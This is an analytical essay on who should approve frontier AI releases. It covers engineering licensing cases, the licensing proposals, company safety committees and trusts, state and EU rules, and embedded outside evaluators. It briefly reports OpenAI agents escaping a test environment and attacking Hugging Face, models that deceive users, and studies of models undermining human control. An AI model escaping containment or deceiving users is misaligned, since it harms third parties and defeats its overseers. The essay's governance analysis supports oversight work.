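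Engineers may seal only work done under their responsible charge, meaning their direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* similarly forbids members to sign plans that they did not direct or that lie outside their competence. One engineer may sign for a whole project, but only if a qualified engineer has signed each technical part.

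When someone complains about an engineer, the board can investigate, hold a hearing, and then reprimand, fine or suspend the engineer or revoke their licence. An engineer who loses the licence can no longer do that kind of work for any employer in the state. The engineer therefore answers to a body that the employer doesn't control, and that body can act without anyone first winning a lawsuit.

The code's first rule is to hold public safety "paramount". An engineer who is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If an employer insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, tell the authorities and withdraw from the project. These duties apply even when an engineer has promised confidentiality. In one case, NSPE's ethics board judged that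 an engineer acted unethically by honouring an agreement to keep an inspection confidential and telling nobody outside about the building's safety violations. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had no comparable body to tell them what they could share with METR.

NSPE's code binds only its members, and it has legal force only where a state board has adopted similar rules, as many have. Its duty to hold public safety "paramount" is also less demanding than the word suggests. Engineers build bridges even though every bridge carries some risk of collapse. They follow building codes that set how strong a structure must be, and cities and states accepted the remaining risk when they adopted those codes. An engineer who withholds a seal can therefore cite a public standard, but no such standard exists for how often a frontier model may help with a cyberattack.

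### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers don't need a licence. State laws commonly exempt people who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, and by common estimates about 80% of engineers are unlicensed. An unlicensed engineer can usually design a car's brakes but not a small public footbridge. Defenders of the exemption argue that manufacturers are liable for their products and that other regulators inspect the most dangerous ones.

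A gas disaster in Massachusetts showed one weakness of this arrangement. In September 2018 a utility's crew replaced an old main in the Merrimack Valley, but the plans left the pressure sensors attached to the disused pipe. As the pressure in that pipe fell, the control system pushed more gas into the live ones. Fires and explosions damaged more than 100 buildings and killed one person. State law had exempted the utility from having a licensed engineer approve such plans. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption, and Massachusetts did so within months. A licensed engineer might also have missed the sensors, but requiring one's approval would have given someone outside the construction team a personal reason to look for them.

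Companies that build AI models are more like manufacturers than like firms that design bridges. So if a state declared AI development a branch of engineering but kept its licensing exemption for manufacturers, most of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic could keep working without a licence.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring about 200. The second-floor walkway had hung directly beneath the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so the rods held up each walkway directly. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one connecting the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other hanging the lower walkway from the upper walkway's beams.

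The shorter rods were easier to make, but they doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, which then had to support both walkways instead of one. Federal investigators found that the connections in the first design would have had only about 60% of the strength that the building code required. Doubling the load cut this to about 30%.

Jack Gillum's seal was on the structural plans, and Daniel Duncan was his project engineer. Their firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the new connections would hold. In 1985, a Missouri administrative judge found both men grossly negligent, and they lost their licences. They had argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator, but a state appeals court rejected this and upheld the penalties in 1988. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

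Nobody had overruled Gillum or Duncan about the connections, so a duty to speak up when overruled couldn't have helped. The danger went unnoticed because nobody did the check that the approval was supposed to rest on. Licensing did settle who had to answer, even though several firms had handled the drawings, as people who want one accountable person would hope. But that came more than four years after the collapse. If Tarn required Ruiz's signature before a launch, the form should list the tests she ran, because a signature alone wouldn't show that she had run any.

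### The Citicorp Center repair

In 1978, a student's questions led the structural engineer William LeMessurier to recheck his design for Citicorp Center, a finished 59-storey tower in New York that stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. He calculated that diagonal winds put much more stress on the tower's braces than he had allowed for. His firm had also let the builders bolt joints that he had meant them to weld. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that damped the tower's sway, a storm strong enough to topple it would strike about once every 16 years.

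LeMessurier risked his reputation and his firm by telling Citicorp and city officials about the flaw. Welders strengthened the joints at night over the following weeks, and a hurricane that threatened New York in September turned out to sea. His disclosure became a standard example of the duty to put the public first. But he ran his own firm, and his client agreed to the repair. The case shows that a professional may report his own mistake at great personal risk, but not what an employee would do if the company refused to act.

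Less admirably, officials secretly planned an evacuation of the surrounding blocks. The people who worked and lived there heard only that the tower was having some strengthening work, and a newspaper strike kept most reporters away. The full story came out in the *New Yorker* in 1995. Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, later criticised the engineers and the bank for misleading the public, leaving people in danger without their knowledge, and keeping other engineers from learning about the mistake for almost 17 years.

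Kremer's criticism of the 17 years of silence seems right. The first few weeks are harder to judge, because an alarm might have caused panic and the repair was quick. LeMessurier told the city, which was surely an appropriate authority, but NSPE's current code also forbids statements that omit a material fact. An engineer who finds a serious flaw in an AI model faces a similar problem, since disclosing it immediately could help attackers. A licensing rule for AI could let the engineer tell a regulator first and require the company to tell the public by a set date.

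### The software licence that few people wanted

In June 1998, the Texas board voted to issue licences in software engineering. Supporters hoped this would improve programmers' education and work. In May 1999, the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, called licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later, the ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

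ACM (2002) gave two main reasons against licensing software engineers. First, they would have to become Professional Engineers, which meant studying subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics that had little to do with their work. Second, the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce dependable software, and the field's knowledge was too limited to promise that. According to an account of the council's debate in Communications of the ACM, members also feared that the society's involvement would "lull people into thinking we do know how to assure the public safety".

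By May 2002, Texas had licensed 44 software engineers. A waiver let applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, skip both exams if they provided more endorsements and passed closer scrutiny. Opponents had warned that companies would leave the state, but one advisory committee member knew of no evidence that any had. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM by two professors who had been sceptical from the start, concluded that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it in four years.

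NCEES, the council of state boards that runs the licensing exams, then introduced a national exam in software engineering, which candidates first sat in 2013. Ten state boards had written in support of it, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. In 2013 the chair of the committee that developed the exam wrote in Communications of the ACM that licensing had reached a tipping point. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reported that 15 people took the exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. The first five sittings attracted 81 candidates in all, and 19 people registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES offered the exam for the last time in April 2019.

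The general exam put some people off. IEEE-USA InSight noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background to pass it. But Tim Miller of NCEES gave NSPE a more basic reason: state boards weren't regulating software engineering. Hardly anyone needed the licence to get a job or release a product.

This makes the software experiment weak evidence about whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer or driven companies away. It does show that a voluntary licence gives an engineer almost no authority. If Ruiz had been one of the 44 in Texas and had refused to approve a product, her employer could have asked an unlicensed colleague to approve it instead.

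### Proposals to license AI developers

The most detailed proposal, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), would require a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board of engineers and lay members would decide who needs one, approve technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who break them. Engineers could also face malpractice suits, in which a court would compare their work with the profession's standards. A witness raised the idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University.

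Sharma argued in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) that a licensed engineer would hold "the trump card on development decisions". A hospital can cut its budget but can't make its doctors commit malpractice, and she thinks licensed AI engineers could likewise resist an unsafe deadline.

How well an engineer's sign-off protects the public depends on what the company may do after a refusal. Suppose Tarn employs ten licensed engineers, and each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model, independently of the others. If the first refusal is final, a dangerous model gets through 10% of the time. If Tarn may keep asking until someone agrees, it gets through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). NSPE's code offers slight protection, because engineers in private practice may not review a colleague's work for the same client without that colleague's knowledge, unless the colleague has left the job. A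 board could do better by requiring any later signer to read the refusal and answer it in writing.

NSPE argues more broadly, in an undated position statement, that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE reports that it also told the government's standards institute that a licensed or certified person should have authority to approve or reject the methods of an AI project. The society represents licensed engineers, so it would gain if more work were reserved for them. Its argument could still be right, but NSPE doesn't explain in either statement what a civil or electrical engineer would need to learn before judging a frontier model.

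Other proposals are less developed. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (Suskind, 2025), an opinion article by a surgeon, calls for an oath, but an oath alone would not give engineers the power to stop a release. The technology author Neal Fishman wants governments to license AI systems and hold named decision-makers personally liable, according to a press release promoting his manifesto, *Technology and AI Luminary Neal Fishman Publishes Manifesto Calling for Global Licensing* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

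*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) proposes that the human engineer who submits an AI-made design should keep ultimate accountability for it. This fits existing law fairly well, because an engineer can check a proposed structure against known loads and codes whether a person or an AI designed it. Signing off on the AI system itself is different, because nobody can yet check a frontier model that way.

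Recent proposals mostly concern products and organisations. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wants companies to prove to a federal regulator that new models are safe, as drugmakers must for new drugs, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would license independent verification organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that puts the main duties on the largest developers and registers their outside evaluators with the government. A country could adopt such rules and license people as well, just as the United States licenses both nuclear plants and the people who operate their reactors.

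### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for a licence

Licensing suits structural engineers because they share a body of knowledge, the law can define their work, exams can test them, a board can punish them, and one person can vouch for a design. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

**Agreed knowledge.** An ordinary calculation would have exposed the fault in the Hyatt walkways, but none can show that a frontier model will stay within its instructions. Even tests gave conflicting results on whether GPT-6 Astra did so better than its predecessor. There is more agreement on smaller matters, such as how many trials without a failure are needed to support a claim about a failure rate. Sharma points to basic statistics and to methods of attacking a model to find its faults, but she admits that AI standards are "threadbare" beside psychiatry's diagnostic manual.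 Thousands of experts took six years to write that manual, and an AI manual finished today after six years of work would have been started before ChatGPT was released.

**A defined scope of practice.** Sharma would let the board decide what counts as AI engineering, including whether testing a model does. If testing didn't count, Ruiz wouldn't need a licence. Sharma would also exempt research laboratories and open-source communities, because they aren't building products for the public. This would leave a serious gap for frontier models, because they can do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and because nobody can recall published weights. Drawing the boundary would also be contentious, since legislators still disagree about whether ordinary computing is engineering. NSPE's *New Hampshire Rejects Redefinition of Engineering* (2025) reports that engineers'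 groups helped to stop a bill that would have excluded computing from the legal definition. It would be easier to define one act that needs a licence, such as signing the evaluation report on a frontier model, wherever the company intends to use the model.

**Testable competence.** NCEES builds an exam by surveying practitioners about what the job requires, and it generally updates the civil engineering exams every five to seven years, ENR reported. That is too slow for AI. There may also be too few candidates, since NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. A practical test might work better. Examiners could give each candidate a model with several hidden faults, which would change every year, and a fixed amount of computing time. They would then grade how many faults the candidate found and how honestly the candidate's report described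 what remained unknown. This would test skill at evaluating models, but no exam can measure skill at predicting rare disasters.

Congress could create an **independent disciplinary body** by passing a law, so this condition is the easiest to meet on paper. Sharma suggests public funding, open proceedings, as many members from outside the practice as from inside it, and perhaps a separate agency for enforcement. She acknowledges that state medical boards are short of money and slow to punish. Most people who can judge a frontier evaluation work for one of a few companies, so on an AI board they would be judging colleagues or rivals. The board would also need access to confidential test results. And legislatures can weaken boards they have created. According to NSPE, one Florida bill would eventually have eliminated the state's engineering board.

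**Work one person can vouch for.** An engineer can sign for a whole building because the parts affect each other in known ways. If the foundations, frame and wiring each meet their standards, the building is probably sound. Suppose one person at Tarn signs for the training data, another for the training and a third for the safeguards. All three could be right about their own work and the finished model could still deceive its users, because nobody knows how to infer its behaviour from those parts. AI tools make the problem worse by doing some of the work that the signature covers. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that licensing systems have "no vocabulary for what the credential asserts" in such cases. Its suggestions include narrower credentials for particular AI-assisted tasks and strict liability for whatever the holder signs.

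A licence to sign an evaluation report would therefore be easier to justify than a licence to build AI. Like a Qualified Person, Ruiz would vouch only for her own checks, including how much she trusts the results. A licensing board could punish her for a false or careless report, but requiring her signature wouldn't stop a company from launching a model after 6 successful attacks unless the law set a limit on such attacks, as a building code does for the strength of a beam.

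### Premature standards, barriers to entry and scapegoats

ACM objected that a licence implies more knowledge than the field has, and this objection applies even more strongly to frontier AI. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) finds little agreement on what duties AI developers owe the public. For now, he would make them strictly liable, so that they pay for harm they cause whether or not they were careless. He expects that as AI becomes an ordinary part of society, courts will move to a professional standard for work that requires judgement and on which experts can't agree.

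Sharma instead sees this immaturity as a reason for licensing. She thinks a licensing system would force the field to develop standards, and that even crude minimum rules could prohibit the worst practices. Some members of ACM's panel had hoped licensing would do the same for software. There is little evidence of this from Texas, where the Rice professors saw no effect on education or practice after four years, but almost nobody there needed the licence. The danger ACM described is also smaller if the signature covers only a test report. Readers might still take the signature as a promise of safety, so the report's first page should state the main dangers that Ruiz couldn't rule out.

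Licences also keep people out, sometimes for no good reason. Sharma quotes a finding that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Engineers have also misused safety arguments. NSPE once banned members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Sarah Matin, an engineer in Florida, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) that "there's a reason there's a barrier to entry", which is the usual reply to criticism of licensing.

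Her reply is strongest where customers can't judge the work and mistakes hurt strangers, and both are true of frontier AI. Licensing would probably do little harm to competition, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a few licensed evaluators. It could do more harm to research. The Rice professors feared that compulsory licensing would stop leading researchers from advising companies, and an AI licence could similarly exclude a self-taught hacker who finds flaws others miss. The law could avoid this by letting anyone test a model and requiring a licence only for the person who signs the report.

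Scapegoating is the most serious of these worries. Before the Hyatt collapse, the engineers had reportedly asked for a representative on site during construction, and the owner refused to pay for one. The engineers still deserved to lose their licences, because checking the connections needed only a calculation, but the owner had no licence that could be revoked. At an AI company, executives control the launch date, the testing budget and the computing power. If Ruiz alone had to sign, they could cut her testing short and blame her when the model caused harm.

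Sharma answers that employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, and that courts would ask whether an engineer had followed the profession's standards rather than treat every bad outcome as negligence. NSPE's code also lets engineers ask employers to cover their liability, except for gross negligence. These protections would do more to protect Ruiz's savings than her career. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* instead proposes making executives fear criminal charges as well as lawsuits. That would put pressure on the people with the most control, but it wouldn't give them the test results.

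The law could require two signatures on the report. Ruiz would sign for the evidence and list any test she had asked for but couldn't run. The chief executive would sign below her to accept the residual risk. If he had cut her testing from three weeks to one, the report would include that fact above his signature.

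## Boards, trusts and outside assessors that can check a release

A law that made Tarn's chief executive sign for the residual risk would show who had accepted it, but it wouldn't let anyone stop him. Directors, trustees, regulators and outside assessors can check a company's leadership, but many have only a right to be informed. A director who learns on Wednesday that Ruiz's tests went badly can ask questions, object or resign. If she can also order a delay, she doesn't have to persuade the chief executive, but that power is of little use if nobody tells her about the tests until after Thursday's launch.

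### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left the committee in September, and the SSC became an independent committee of four directors. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

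OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch without the rest of the board. The SSC would also approve a framework defining the criteria for a successful launch, so it could help set the standard before anyone knew whether a given model would meet it.

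The attorneys general of California and Delaware settled what power OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have in October 2025. A charity controlled OpenAI, so the company needed both officials to accept its plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. After investigating and negotiating for a year and a half, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025).

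Under the agreed terms, the SSC remains a committee of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions. This is stricter than Delaware's rule for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh safety against stockholders' profits.

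The SSC formally has a veto, but it is not fully independent of the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's. At the time of the restructuring, the other three members sat on both boards, so in halting a release they would be overruling a business they also helped to direct.

There is no public record of the SSC stopping or delaying a model. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether it ever had, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has disclosed that the SSC reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a model it released in September 2024. Two years later, when the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained the decision to CBS News, but the remarks CBS published don't mention the committee. The SSC may have influenced releases privately, but outsiders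 can't tell whether its veto has had any effect.

The SSC also depends on what management knows. In November 2026, California sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has investigated openly, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has yet to test the allegations, but if leadership didn't know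 that agents had escaped, its briefings couldn't have warned the SSC.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) checks leadership mainly by choosing directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock, which lets them elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. This is a strong power because directors can dismiss a chief executive, but it is too slow to stop a launch that is days away. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

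The trust comes closest to having a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, because the board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. If a model could help someone plan a biological attack and leadership argued that rival models already offer similar help, the trustees could refuse to approve the report. If leadership argued instead that Anthropic's own safeguards made the risk acceptable, it wouldn't need the trustees' approval. Leadership therefore has a reason to rely on the safeguards argument, even when it would be more honest to cite marginal risk.

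The trustees also approve a report rather than each launch. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. A new model can easily come out between reports, although the policy provides for updates on individual models. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve every model above a certain capability level before deployment, which they think would add little burden and make the company more accountable.

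In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust powers over outside reviews and briefings, which mostly give the trustees better information. Before then, the new policy guaranteed an outside review only if Anthropic had significantly redacted its report on a "highly capable" model. Such a model could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security. Williams and Freund had complained that in other cases Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The trustees can now reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but Anthropic's leadership still proposes the candidates.

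### What part-time directors would need

Of the SSC's four members in 2024, only Kolter was an AI researcher. The others could rely on experts, but someone who has never run an evaluation may struggle to tell a weak test from a strong one, especially if management writes the summary.

Directors also have little time to review each release. Suppose four directors each give a company 250 hours a year, spend half of that on safety, and review ten major releases. Each director then has about 12 hours per release, including meetings. By comparison, Apollo Research, an independent group that tests whether models deceive people, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is roughly 4,000 hours of work on four questions.

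Directors can't repeat the tests, but they can ask what the standard was before testing began, who set it, which planned tests weren't run and whether any evaluator disagreed. Blue Bell's directors could have asked whether any listeria tests had come back positive, even if they knew little microbiology.

A committee would need its own staff before it could trust the answers it gets. Two or three experienced evaluators might be enough if they could see the raw results, question anyone who worked on them and order another test. The committee should hire them and set their pay, so that the chief executive couldn't dismiss one for an unwelcome report. OpenAI promised the SSC regular contact with "representatives" of its safety teams, but it matters a great deal who picks them. If Tarn's management sent Ruiz's supervisor, the directors might never hear that she had found all 6 successful attacks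 in the last hour.

Reviewers would also need time between the final report and the launch. Five working days would let Tarn's committee read the evidence, interview Ruiz and ask for one more test. Unless the review overlapped with other preparations, every customer would wait a week longer. The committee might therefore review only new flagship models and large changes in access this way.

### What outside rules say about responsibility

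The European Union's code of practice goes furthest in directing companies to allocate responsibility for severe risks. Companies should specify who oversees these risks, who owns and manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance that it is adequate. Those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do this work. A company can still choose the individuals and let the chief executive make the final decision.

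OpenAI divides responsibility partly by geography. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and that subsidiary's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. An American subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law. Management presents important changes to the framework to both the Irish board and the SSC. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

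The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. Since August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is the clearest power over a release that any of these rules gives a public body, although companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

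California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and inform officers and directors of those reports every quarter. The act protects staff who warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't protect private evaluators such as METR.

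New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later dropped that ban, and the amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mostly resembles California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois will go further by requiring audits from 2028. An audit can show that Tarn skipped a test it had promised to run, but the finding doesn't by itself stop a launch.

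In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

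| Rule | Does it name who decides on a release? | Does it require disclosure? | Can anyone use it to block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but the company must allocate responsibility for risk | Yes, to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary | Not under the code; the Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No; the company describes its own governance | Yes, to the public and the state | No |
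| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No; the company describes its own governance | Yes, to the public and the state | No, since the state dropped the ban |
| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | No; an audit checks the company's conduct | Yes, to the auditor | Not through the audit itself |
| White House Accord | No | Only as a voluntary pledge of outside assessment | No |

Disclosure rules can still affect a launch. Once Tarn has published a limit of 2 successful attacks, its chief executive can't quietly release a model that allowed 6 without making the published framework false. A prosecutor can then compare his conduct with that limit. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses this approach, although its main claims are under older consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants the court to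 order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. A judge could therefore restrict a company's work even though no American rule in the table lets an official approve or refuse a release.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Companies used to invite outside testers mainly to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier. A model's danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge from the model alone.

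In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic began in October with six researchers from METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

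Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The biosafety group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them. The consulting firm Accenture, another evaluator, may not be fully independent. Anthropic pays for its assessment, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

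OpenAI announced a more limited programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

- Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether they try to, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
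- Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

These are serious technical questions, but the assessors have less access than employees do. They can't read the company's Slack messages, and critics told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can have substantive conversations with staff OpenAI has approved, but must involve the company before having them with other employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

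In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than OpenAI agreed to. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles contract research more than an audit. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, would come closest to examining the release decision, because OpenAI intends to share how test results influence that decision.

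Apollo's publication terms can stop it from reporting what an assessor learns, so readers might know that something is missing but not what it is. For example, if an approved employee tells an assessor that a manager cut a test short, Apollo can publish this only if it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable.

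An assessor's limited access to evidence could matter more than its skill. In an earlier invented example, an executive wrongly cleared 20% of dangerous models. Suppose an independent assessor also misses 20% when given all the evidence, and leadership acts on everything the assessor finds. Together they let through 4% of dangerous models. If, for half the dangerous models, the only warning is in material the assessor can't see, the assessor misses 60% of all dangerous models (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), and 12% get through.

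Even full access has limits. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that banks get larger teams, rotating staff and procedures built up over decades, and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. A team of six can still investigate a few important claims well if it chooses the claims itself. Bank supervisors can also order a bank to change its practices, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that its embedded assessors can stop a release.

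### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Anyone who checks a release, inside the company or out, has to compare the evidence with a standard, and each company still largely writes its own. A company with a strict standard may lose customers to a rival with a loose one. Stricter monitoring also takes more computing power, adding about 20% in overhead at OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents.

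*People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 by OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

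OpenAI wants to measure progress towards the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives a passage of *N* tokens a total probability *P*, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*). For example, a model that gives each token in the passage a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity is an awkward basis for a shared rule because it depends on how a company divides text into pieces. Suppose two models give a 100-word passage the same total probability, 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰. One company divides the passage into 100 pieces and gets a perplexity of 2⁶, or 64. The other divides it into 150 and gets 2⁴, or 16. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces, but they would also have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of training.

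OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose November 22 essay laid the groundwork for the proposal, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare across laboratories. They also don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI has published its own models' figures over time, but outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity would probably also have given little warning of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model can predict text well and still mislead its users. The proposal allows for other evaluations, which would have to catch many such faults.

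The proposal leaves open who would decide whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient, and what would happen to a company that went ahead without them. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. A threshold would add little to existing policies if each company judged itself, but companies that had to convince a regulator or one another could no longer lower a standard to suit their own launch.

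OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that also slow its rivals. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its autumn training pause hurt its competitive position and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A shared standard would still address the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. But if a few leading developers wrote the standard, they could choose measures that suited their own methods. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the thresholds as applying before developers build more powerful systems, so the thresholds could restrict a company well before it planned a release.

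### Whether outside checks only move the argument elsewhere

Sceptics can object that all these arrangements involve more people without settling who is competent to decide. If Tarn's chief executive can't judge Ruiz's evidence, its directors probably can't either. If they hire an assessor, someone has to judge the assessor, and a regulator who reviews the result needs experts too.

Few people are qualified to do this work, which supports this objection. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo, which now assesses OpenAI. His colleague Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. Assessors may soften a finding about a company that could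 later hire them or buy their firm. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which reduce this problem but don't increase the number of qualified people.

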